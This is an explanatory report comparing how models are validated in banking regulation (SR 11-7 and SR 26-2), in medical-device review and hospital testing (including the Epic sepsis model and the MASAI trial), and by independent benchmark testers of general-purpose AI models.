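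| Periodic review | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model |
| Independence | Detailed advice on reporting lines, pay and authority | Rigour matters more than organisational structure |
| Vendor models | Banks should require evidence and test results from the vendor | Banks should try to understand the model, though the vendor may withhold code and data |
| Force | Examiners often treated it as binding | Not following it brings no supervisory criticism |
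| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Outside its scope |

The earlier threshold was $1 billion in assets, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new threshold is $30 billion, but the Federal Reserve and the other agencies say that the guidance may also be relevant to a smaller bank if it uses many complex models or does unusual business. A bank above the threshold can do less for a model that it considers immaterial. It may only need to list the model, monitor its performance and notice if it becomes more important.

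The narrower definition would probably still cover the London Whale's VaR model, which ran in spreadsheets but used a complex statistical method rather than simple arithmetic. However, the 2011 guidance warned that spreadsheets built by their users were prone to error, and described how to check that code and data were correct. Orrick points out that the detailed passages on verifying code, studying overrides, back-testing VaR and running models in parallel have been removed.

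The change on independence is smaller than it looks, because the agencies had already said in 2011 that independence "should be judged by actions and outcomes", and they still want validators who are objective and have enough standing to get a model changed. The London Whale case supports their view that a separate team isn't enough. But judging the rigour of a review takes an examiner much more time and expertise than checking a reporting line. A bank that merges its developers and validators may now find it easier to argue that nothing important has changed.

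Vendor models still need validation, by the bank's own staff or by outsiders. In 2011 the agencies advised a bank that couldn't see a vendor's code to rely more on varying the inputs and comparing the outputs with another model's. They also wanted it to plan for the vendor going out of business. SR 26-2 has less detail, but still recommends comparing a vendor's model with actual outcomes. A bank that buys a credit score can do this with its own borrowers' defaults, whatever the vendor keeps secret. The agencies are separately revising their advice on outside suppliers. *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (Federal Reserve, 2026) announced the proposal in September, and the agencies extended the comment period in November.

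Examiners can't criticise a bank simply for departing from the guidance, though they can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. This limit could make it hard for them to intervene early, since a neglected model may look harmless until it loses money.

### Defenders and critics

The main defence of the change is that the old guidance had come to be applied as a set of rules. According to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners had long treated it as if it had the force of law, and many people found it too prescriptive yet unclear in important places. Orrick reports that the industry and the OCC said the guidance had been stricter in practice than the agencies intended, especially for community banks. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they didn't have to validate every model each year. A community bank with three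 simple models that spends its budget on annual paperwork may have less left for checking the most important one.

Critics of the guidance worry most about AI. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, accepts that SR 11-7 was a poor fit for language models and that applying it rigidly was slowing their adoption, but objects that the agencies removed the old framework for these systems without replacing it. When one AI agent passes its output to the next, a mistake can spread through a whole process, and there may be no single model owner responsible for it. The American Bankers Association, by contrast, welcomed the guidance because it left room for responsible innovation.

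The article also warns banks not to rely too much on the word "guidance". Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, had concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law governs which documents agencies must submit to Congress, so the finding doesn't show that every recommendation was binding. But banks have good reason to expect examiners to keep asking about the same things.

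Some politicians want tighter supervision. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, which have kept agentic AI out of their guidance. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee called on regulators to scrap recent limits on when examiners can criticise banks. Those limits cover much more than model validation, but they would also affect an examiner who found a badly validated model.

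The old guidance didn't prevent the London Whale losses, and nobody has shown that annual reviews improve models. But SR 26-2 gives banks more freedom and examiners less leverage, so it depends heavily on banks wanting to find their own mistakes.

### Generative AI in American banks

The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2 because they consider it "novel and rapidly evolving". Other machine learning, such as a model that scores loan applications, is still covered. Both definitions of a model require a quantitative estimate, so much of what a language model produces, such as a drafted letter, wouldn't have met either one anyway.

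In April the OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the agencies would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". They do not appear to have done so by November 2026. FINOS's *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026) treated the exclusion as an opportunity for banks to influence the eventual rules.

By June, examiners were raising AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, now have a list of questions and documents for their examiners to use.

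On 4 November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence*, a framework for its examiners on banks' use of AI. Most of its 16 components concern controls, such as privacy, cybersecurity and human oversight. Only a few, chiefly model risk management, performance monitoring and testing, directly address how well a system does its job. A bank could therefore prepare thoroughly for an examination and still know little about how accurate its AI assistant is.

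A bank could apply stronger controls and more independent validation where a failure would do more harm, and give less weight to how technically sophisticated the system is. The OCC (2026) gives the example of a simple rule-based agent that can start payments, which may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps employees draft documents. SR 26-2 would not count the simple agent as a model.

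Suppose two systems each make 10,000 decisions a month and get 2% of them wrong. One drafts replies to customers, and employees catch 90% of its 200 mistakes before the replies are sent, so 20 reach customers. The other freezes accounts without human review, so 200 customers wrongly lose access to their money. A 2% error rate might be acceptable for the first system but not for the second.

The framework also recognises that averages can hide rare events that could cause serious harm, so monitoring may cover both these events and average performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The law firm emphasises that the framework creates no new requirements. The framework gives banks a better idea of what examiners may ask, but not of which answers would be good enough.

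### Rules in other countries

Regulators elsewhere have mostly brought AI into their rules on models or written separate rules for it.

| Regulator | Document and date | Treatment of AI |
|---|---|---|
| UK Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) | Supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024 | Covers AI models under the same principles as others |
| European Central Bank (ECB) | Guide to internal models, revised in July 2025 | Has a section on machine learning in models that set capital requirements |
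| Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) | Guideline E-23, published in September 2025 and due to take effect in May 2027 | Includes AI and machine learning in its definition of a model |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) | Proposed guidelines on AI risk, November 2025 | Covers AI of all kinds, including generative AI and agents |

The British definition of a model is broader than the American one because it includes methods with qualitative outputs. A language model that sorts complaints into categories could therefore fall under SS1/23, and the bank would need to have it independently validated. SS1/23 applies only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements, so it doesn't cover many smaller banks.

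The ECB's guide is narrower. It explains how the ECB applies EU law to the models that banks use to calculate capital, so it wouldn't help much with a customer-service chatbot. Banks need a supervisor's permission to use these capital models, and a bank that uses machine learning in one should be able to explain the results and show that the extra complexity improves performance.

OSFI's guideline applies to insurers as well as banks, and lets them adjust the amount of work to the risk of each model. Singapore's proposal goes further by treating AI as a separate subject. These regulators generally do not require a third party to validate a model. Like the American agencies, they accept validators inside the bank who are independent of the developers.

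### Validating a language model in a bank

Good figures on how banks validate language models are scarce. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% were using AI, and 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used. About a third of the uses came from outside suppliers. The American Banker article cites a 2026 Deloitte report in which only 21% of companies had mature governance for AI agents, though close to three-quarters planned to deploy them within two years. The Deloitte report covers companies in general, not just banks, and a company with mature governance may not have measured how well its agents perform.

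MAS reviewed selected banks in 2024 and found that they generally used generative AI to help employees, not to make decisions alone. For AI in general, the banks tended to require independent validation for higher-risk uses and accept a colleague's review for lower-risk ones. *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (Xiao, 2026) described American banks in April 2026 as still racing to understand the risks of multi-purpose generative AI systems.

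Suppose a bank buys an assistant like the clinics' to find reports of fraud among its customers' messages. The three parts of a traditional validation still apply, but the validators must shift their effort. They can't say much about conceptual soundness, because neither they nor the vendor can fully explain how the language model reaches an answer. They can still ask whether a language model is a sensible choice, and compare it with a search for phrases such as "I didn't make this payment".

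The validators have to rely mostly on outcomes analysis. They can have fraud specialists label a random sample of the bank's own messages and calculate the assistant's sensitivity and specificity, as the clinics' validator did. Later they can check their labels against the bank's fraud investigations. Some customers will report a payment they had forgotten making, so an investigation may find no fraud even though the assistant was right to flag the message. The validators should decide beforehand whether the assistant's job is to find fraud or to find customers who report it.

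An assistant that drafts replies is harder to validate because one message can have many good answers. Two specialists could independently check a sample of drafts for wrong amounts, invented policies and missing warnings. They would need to decide in advance which mistakes are serious, since a wrong account number should count for more than a clumsy sentence.

If the bank has nobody who can do this, it can hire an outside firm. In ProSight's *How SR 26-2 changes the model risk playbook*, a practitioner argues that banks can defend such arrangements if the outsiders have enough expertise and the authority to challenge a model's owners. A bank could give them that authority by agreeing in the contract not to switch on the assistant until a senior risk officer has answered their findings in writing.

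## Practice in medicine

American banks usually validate their own models. In medicine, the company that makes an AI product tests it, and a regulator or certifier reviews the company's evidence before the product goes on sale. Hospitals and academics can test the product again, but usually nobody requires them to.

### Who produces and who reviews the evidence

| | What they do | What they usually don't do |
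|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Collects the data, runs the tests and writes them up | Test the product on each buyer's patients |
| FDA | Reviews the submission, and can ask for more or refuse | Repeat the tests |
| EU notified body | Reviews the evidence and the quality management system, and issues the certificate | Repeat the tests |
| Hospital | Chooses the product and often the alarm threshold, and may test it on its own records | See the data the manufacturer trained it on |
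| Academic researchers | Publish tests, sometimes across several hospitals | Test a product before hospitals start using it |

Most AI devices reach the American market through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If there is no such product and the risk is low or moderate, the manufacturer can use the De Novo route. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence. Under 510(k), an AI product can count as equivalent to one without AI if it has the same intended use and, among other things, doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, according to the FDA. 510(k) clearance therefore doesn't show that patients do better with the product than without it.

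In the EU, software that informs diagnosis or treatment normally needs a certificate from a notified body. The manufacturer must show in a clinical evaluation that the software's output is medically meaningful, that the software calculates it correctly, and that it works for the intended patients. The notified body checks whether the evidence supports those claims.

### The evidence the FDA wants

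In its January 2025 draft guidance, the FDA recommends that manufacturers keep test data away from the people developing the model, and generally take those data from different sites from those that supplied the training data. If doctors at one clinic put a ruler in their photographs of melanomas, for example, a model trained on those photographs may learn to associate rulers with cancer. It would then do well on test photographs from the same clinic, because the melanomas in them would also appear with rulers.

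The agency suggests mixing large academic hospitals with community ones, and gives "at least three geographically diverse US clinical sites" as an example of what may be appropriate. It allows foreign data, but the manufacturer should explain how the patients and their care compare with those in the US.

Testing at three sites is much better than testing at one, but it can't show how much performance varies across the country. If a model works badly at one hospital in five, the chance that three randomly chosen sites include none of those hospitals is 0.8³, or about 51%. The manufacturer also picks the sites, and may pick hospitals with unusually good records.

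The FDA wants manufacturers to explain how they established the right answers. If clinicians supplied the reference standard, the submission should state how many there were, how qualified they were, what information they saw and how often they disagreed. It should also explain how cases without a clear answer were handled. Manufacturers should report results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease, site and equipment, and sometimes by the user's skill.

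A manufacturer may also need to do human factors testing, which looks for user mistakes that could seriously harm someone. For example, a model might correctly estimate a patient's risk at 0.8, meaning 80%, and a hurried nurse might read it as 0.8%. The device would be unsafe even though the model would pass an accuracy test.

After a product goes on sale, its manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. A slow decline in accuracy may not cause any that can be traced to the software. The FDA encourages manufacturers to watch for such changes, but it generally doesn't require a performance monitoring plan in a 510(k) submission. A hospital may therefore be the first to notice that a product has become less accurate.

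The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* had put its completion on the FDA's second-priority list. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency moved it to the top list for fiscal 2027. Even the final version will contain recommendations, not requirements.

### Approving updates in advance

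A manufacturer that significantly changes a device normally has to return to the FDA. Since the law changed in December 2022, manufacturers have been able to ask the agency to authorise planned changes in advance, when it reviews the device. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024. By then it had authorised plans in all three review routes, according to Healthcare Dive. The current version of the guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025).

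A plan has three parts, which Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, describe in detail:

- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for each change, covering the data, retraining, tests, acceptance criteria, release to users, and conditions for going back to the old version;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

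The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission if it follows the plan exactly. If an update fails its acceptance criteria, the plan doesn't cover it. The FDA's examples show how narrow the permission is:

| Product | A plan could cover | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Retraining the model to reduce false alarms | Adding a new kind of prediction |
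| Skin-lesion tool | Running it on more smartphones that meet a minimum camera standard | Adding heat imaging, or offering the tool to patients |

The clinics' vendor could use such a plan to fix its false alarms, with the clinics' pass mark as the acceptance criterion. It should test every update against that fixed mark as well as against the previous version. If each update were allowed to lose up to one percentage point of sensitivity from the previous version, five updates could lower sensitivity from 93% to 88% without any update failing.

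The rules also prevent similar drift between products. According to the FDA, a competitor that seeks clearance by comparing its product with one that has a change control plan must use the version from before the planned changes. It can use an updated version only after that version has itself been cleared.

A change control plan makes updates faster, which can benefit patients, but the manufacturer, not an independent tester, runs the tests and decides whether an update has passed. Users should at least learn what changed, because the FDA can require release notes with a summary of the supporting evidence. Other countries may follow the American approach. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for such plans, according to *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

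### Software that escapes review

Some software that advises doctors isn't legally a medical device, so the FDA doesn't review it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains where the agency draws the line. It first issued this version on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), software has to meet four conditions to escape:

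- It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or treatment guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- The professional can review the reasons for a recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The main change in 2026 concerns software that gives only one recommendation. The FDA still considers such software a device, but it doesn't intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency hasn't defined "clinically appropriate", so developers can't be sure when this exception applies.

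Small differences in intended use can determine whether a product gets reviewed. A tool that estimates someone's risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can go without FDA review, but the FDA will regulate it if it predicts trouble within the next 24 hours. Similarly, software can summarise a radiologist's findings without review, but it needs review if it produces the findings from the scan.

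The FDA makes this distinction because people rely more on automated advice when they are short of time. It doesn't think a professional can independently check the basis for a recommendation during a critical, time-sensitive task. The clinics' assistant would probably be a device, because nurses have to act on its flags within an hour.

Developers of exempt software should still describe their data and validation results in plain language, so that doctors can judge whether the software suits their patients. But no regulator checks that description before the software goes on sale, so a hospital's own test may be the only independent one.

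The rules for generative AI are less settled. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to evaluate generative AI devices before and after they go on sale. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the FDA's approach as competency-based. Devices would be classified by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this structure but recommends refining it. The Chamber represents device manufacturers and AI developers, as well as health systems that would buy their products.

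### The Epic sepsis model

A hospital discovered one of the best-known failures in medical AI by testing a sepsis-warning model that many others were already using. Epic, whose software stores patient records for many American hospitals, had built the model and reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63.

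At an alarm threshold within the range Epic recommended, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alarm | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 33% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alarms were correct. Doctors had already promptly given antibiotics to many of the flagged patients. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whose treatment was late, or about one useful warning for every 38 alarms.

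Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. Another threshold might have suited Michigan better, but it couldn't have changed the AUROC. The difference in how sepsis was defined probably explains more of the gap. Epic had relied on billing codes, while the Michigan researchers used criteria closer to a clinical diagnosis.

A model's score also depends on when its predictions are made, because it can score well by using signs that doctors already suspect sepsis, such as an order for a blood culture. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.62 when they counted predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded predictions made after doctors had recognised the problem, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation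 of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests of the first version.

That study also draws attention to whether researchers count scores or patients. The model produces a new score repeatedly during a hospital stay, and many researchers judge it by each patient's highest score. Suppose a model scores a healthy patient 72 times, with a 0.5% chance of a false alarm each time. Its specificity per score is 99.5%. If the errors were independent, about 30% of such patients would set off at least one false alarm, so the specificity per patient would be only about 70%. Successive scores usually resemble each other, which would make the real difference smaller. A vendor can honestly quote either figure, so a buyer needs to know which one it is.

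Epic released a second version in November 2022. Each hospital trains it on its own patients, and it uses a newer definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Its results are much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four large health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. But performance varied a lot between institutions, and the model still raised a great many alarms, most of them false. The researchers advise hospitals to test the model locally, plan how staff will handle false positives, and find ways to silence some alerts.

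Epic's second model isn't necessarily bad just because the first version failed, but its results don't show that it helps patients. Local training also makes one hospital's result harder to apply to another, because two hospitals that bought the same product may have models that learned different things.

### What the public record shows about authorised devices

The Epic model got so much attention partly because hundreds of hospitals used it. Most medical AI products get much less outside scrutiny, and many have no publicly available clinical evidence.

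*Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) examined 521 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. It found no published clinical validation data for 226 of them (43%), and only 22 had been through a randomised trial. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) examined the FDA's public summaries for 903 devices. About 56% of the summaries reported a clinical performance study, and 24% stated that the manufacturer had not done one. Fewer than a third of the reported studies gave results by sex.

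A device may have been tested even if no evidence of it is public. Manufacturers submit confidential material that only the FDA sees, so hospitals can't use it. For some products, such as software that removes noise from a scan, laboratory tests may be enough.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues, linked these gaps to product recalls. It found that 60 of 950 authorised AI devices accounted for 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause, and most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation.

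Better validation might have prevented some of the recalls, since a test on real patients could have exposed a measurement error before the product went on sale. But the study is observational, and other explanations fit the same pattern. Publicly traded companies made about 53% of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Their products may be in more hospitals, where more people can find faults. Investors may also push these companies to launch products early, which could lead to both less validation and more mistakes.

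A recall is also an imperfect measure of quality. It can mean that a company found a fault quickly and corrected it, while a device that nobody monitors may never be recalled. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare devices of similar type, age and sales. Until then, a buyer can reasonably treat missing validation as a warning sign, but can't estimate how many recalls a validation requirement would prevent.

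### Independent tests of other products

Independent researchers have often found large differences between commercial products. In *Commercially Available Chest Radiograph AI Tools* (2023), Plesner and colleagues tested four products on chest X-rays from 2,040 patients at Danish hospitals. Sensitivity ranged from 63% to 90% for a collapsed lung and from 62% to 95% for fluid around the lungs. All four products were on sale in Europe, so a hospital that relied on certification alone would not have known how sensitive its product was.

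Tools that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes have spread quickly. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to use Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or their usual methods. Doctors assigned to Nabla spent about 9.5% less time on each note than the control group. For DAX Copilot, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The trial is good evidence about time, but a tool could save time by leaving things out. Doctors in the trial reported occasional errors that mattered clinically, so a hospital should also have someone compare a sample of notes with recordings of the visits.

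When language models advise patients, how people use them can matter more than how accurate the models are on their own. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors. Some participants used one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, and were no better than the control group at deciding where to seek care.

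The participants often left out important details and didn't always follow the models' correct suggestions. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now well behind the best ones, and a newer model might ask better questions. But even a perfect exam score wouldn't show that it does, because exam questions include all the relevant details. Finding out would require another test with members of the public.

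### From accuracy to patients' health

Accuracy alone doesn't determine whether a model helps patients, because doctors may ignore an accurate model or have no better treatment to offer, and even a mediocre one can help if it prompts staff to act sooner. In a 2022 trial in a Cleveland emergency department, Tarabichi and colleagues randomly assigned 598 patients whom the first Epic sepsis model had flagged. Doctors and a pharmacist saw the warning for half of them, and it stayed hidden for the rest. Patients whose warnings were seen got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks.

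This is the same model that did badly in Michigan. The trial was small and took place in one hospital, where a pharmacist was available to follow up the warnings. The Cleveland researchers measured what happened when staff acted on the model's warnings, while the Michigan researchers measured how well it identified patients with sepsis, so the trial doesn't refute the Michigan result.

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an OpenAI model checking their work. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found about 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they reported having recovered. Most patients in primary care get better anyway, so a much larger study might be needed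 to detect a benefit. OpenAI worked on the study with the company that runs the clinics, so an independent team should repeat it.

The strongest evidence on patients comes from breast screening. Sweden normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard method or to one in which commercial AI software first scored the images. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the software's marks to help them. The AI method reduced the number of readings by 44%.

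Finding more cancers at screening isn't enough to prove a benefit, because some of them would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, the ones that doctors diagnose between screening rounds. These include cancers that the radiologists missed and tend to be more dangerous. Gommers and colleagues published the results in *The Lancet* in January 2026:

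| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the AI method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. Because the upper limit was 18%, the trial showed that screening with AI was no worse by that standard, with far less work for radiologists, but it didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. The share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared was the same in both groups, at 98.5%.

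The sensitivity figures need careful reading because radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all 76 would otherwise have been diagnosed within two years, interval cancers should have fallen much more. Some would probably have been found at the next screening, so finding them early may have helped. Others may never have caused symptoms, and treating those does harm. Counting cancers in later screening rounds will help distinguish these two groups. The trial wasn't large enough to show whether AI prevents deaths.

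The result is also specific to one way of using the software. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading for AI to replace. An American hospital that adds AI to a single reader is using it in a way that MASAI didn't test.

Trials like this are slow. MASAI began enrolling women in 2021, and the interval cancer results came almost five years later. By then, a manufacturer may have replaced its software several times. Accuracy tests can show whether a new version still finds the same cancers, but not whether finding additional ones benefits patients. For a product that changes who gets diagnosed or treated, a hospital should therefore want at least one good trial, followed by quicker accuracy tests of each update. A tool that only edits appointment letters doesn't need a trial that measures patients' health.

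### Should every hospital test for itself?

The Epic studies strongly support local validation. The same product has performed very differently in different places, and its second version isn't the same model everywhere. Hospitals also differ in how common a disease is, how they record data and how quickly staff respond to alarms, so a national test can't show how well a model will work at each one.

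Many US hospitals use predictive models without testing them on their own data. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on local data and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with more money and technical staff were more likely to run these checks, so patients at poorer hospitals were more likely to be treated using a model that nobody had tested on similar patients.

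Institutions other than famous universities can also test models locally. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested the model in two county emergency departments in Texas, and their team included staff from the county health system's own data department. But a small rural hospital may have no such department. Having two doctors review 1,000 records each, at ten minutes a record, would take more than 330 hours of their time for one test of one product. The Coalition for Health AI's laboratories might have let hospitals share that work, but they never opened.

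More funding wouldn't solve the problem of having too few cases. A hospital with 20 sepsis cases a year would take five years to collect 100. By then the vendor would probably have changed the model, so the early cases would no longer be a fair test of it.

Hospitals can pool their cases, but the total may hide poor performance at one hospital. If ten hospitals contribute 20 sepsis cases each and the model catches 160 of the 200, its sensitivity is 80%, with a confidence interval of about 74% to 85%. The model could have caught 150 of 180 cases at nine hospitals but only 10 of 20 at the tenth, perhaps because that hospital records temperatures in a format the software can't read.

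A hospital can't prove with only 20 cases that the model is good enough, but it can detect a failure this bad. If the model really caught 83% of cases at the last hospital, as it did at the others, it would catch ten or fewer of 20 less than once in 1,000 tests.

Dividing the work therefore makes sense. A group of similar hospitals, or a university working with them, could measure sensitivity and specificity on a large shared sample. Each hospital would then run the product silently for a few weeks, with staff seeing what it flags but not changing anyone's treatment. They would check that it reads their records correctly, count the alarms per shift, and review every known case of the disease. A hospital that trains its own version would still need a fuller test, because the shared result would come from a different model.

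Vendors should pay some of the cost, since they benefit from the evidence. But if the vendor also supplies the testing tool, the hospital should write down its own definition of a case first and check a sample of records by hand.

Large academic hospitals often build the models they use. A hospital that tests its own model has the right patients but not an independent tester. It could ask a team from another hospital to choose the sample and label the cases, and do the same in return. The two hospitals might judge each other's models too leniently, so a third should occasionally recheck a sample of the results. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has proposed that Congress write separate rules for hospital-built models, so that regulators neither treat them as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI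 models*.

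## Validating general-purpose models and agents

Unlike a hospital's sepsis model, a general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT has no single intended use. One customer has it sort patients' messages and another has it write tax software, so its fitness can be judged only for a specified use. Buyers mostly compare these models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A score measures how well a model did on those tasks, which may not be much like the buyer's.

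### What an overall ranking measures

One widely quoted ranking is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It is a weighted average of nine benchmarks, in which office work, coding, science and general questions each get a quarter of the weight. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* acknowledges that the index may not apply directly to every use. When the company introduced the current version in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest overall score but led on only three of the nine benchmarks (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Five other models led on the other six.

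Another index, from the research group Epoch AI, gave a similar result. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model came first overall but behind Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering. The overall ranking would have misled a company that wanted a programming assistant.

South Korea's government used the Artificial Analysis index as one part of a contest to choose national AI models. The Korean article *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?* (Seo, 2026) reports that Motif 3 scored highest of the entrants on the index, with 47 points, but was eliminated on the overall assessment. The result set off an argument about "benchmaxxing", or tuning a model to raise its benchmark scores without making it much better in general. It's impossible to tell from the score alone whether a developer has done this.

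### Independent testers

| | Artificial Analysis | Epoch AI | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Knowledge, coding, science and office tasks, along with price and speed | Capabilities over time, with a focus on hard mathematics | How long a task AI agents can complete, and the risk of losing control of them |
| Legal form | Company | Nonprofit | Nonprofit |
| Main income | Subscriptions, and private benchmarking for AI companies | Grants, and some paid work for AI companies and governments | Donations, and a small contract with the European AI Office |
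| Usual access | Services open to customers, and sometimes models not yet on general release | Models run in its own published set-up | Free use of models, and sometimes confidential information |

Artificial Analysis sells to some of the companies it ranks. In a 2025 report, it advertised subscriptions that could strengthen a product launch with "independent validation". The company states in *Access the world's leading insights on AI* that providers can't pay for results, changes to its methods or a listing. In an interview summarised in Web Directions' *Artificial Analysis*, the founders also describe a "mystery shopper" policy of running some tests from accounts that don't carry the company's name, which makes it harder for a provider to give them a better model than ordinary customers get. These protections are sensible, but outsiders can't check most of them.

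The largest grant listed in Epoch AI's *Funders* is $22.7 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Epoch AI also lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and discloses that it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. It prefers projects on which it keeps full editorial independence.

METR has accepted no money from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. In the earlier *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, its founder described being open to gifts from individual employees, within limits, and listed free access to models among METR's conflicting incentives. METR still depends on that access, so a developer that disliked its findings could make its work much harder by restricting it.

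All three are far more independent than a developer's marketing department. Their results can help the clinics choose which models to try but can't replace a validation, because none of the three has tested a model on the clinics' messages.

### How the set-up changes a score

The same model can get very different scores depending on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so an AI agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November 2026, but only with a special set-up. It scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

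The difference is mainly in what the model can remember. In the standard set-up, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The special one, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for an earlier version at several effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts:

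| Effort setting | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

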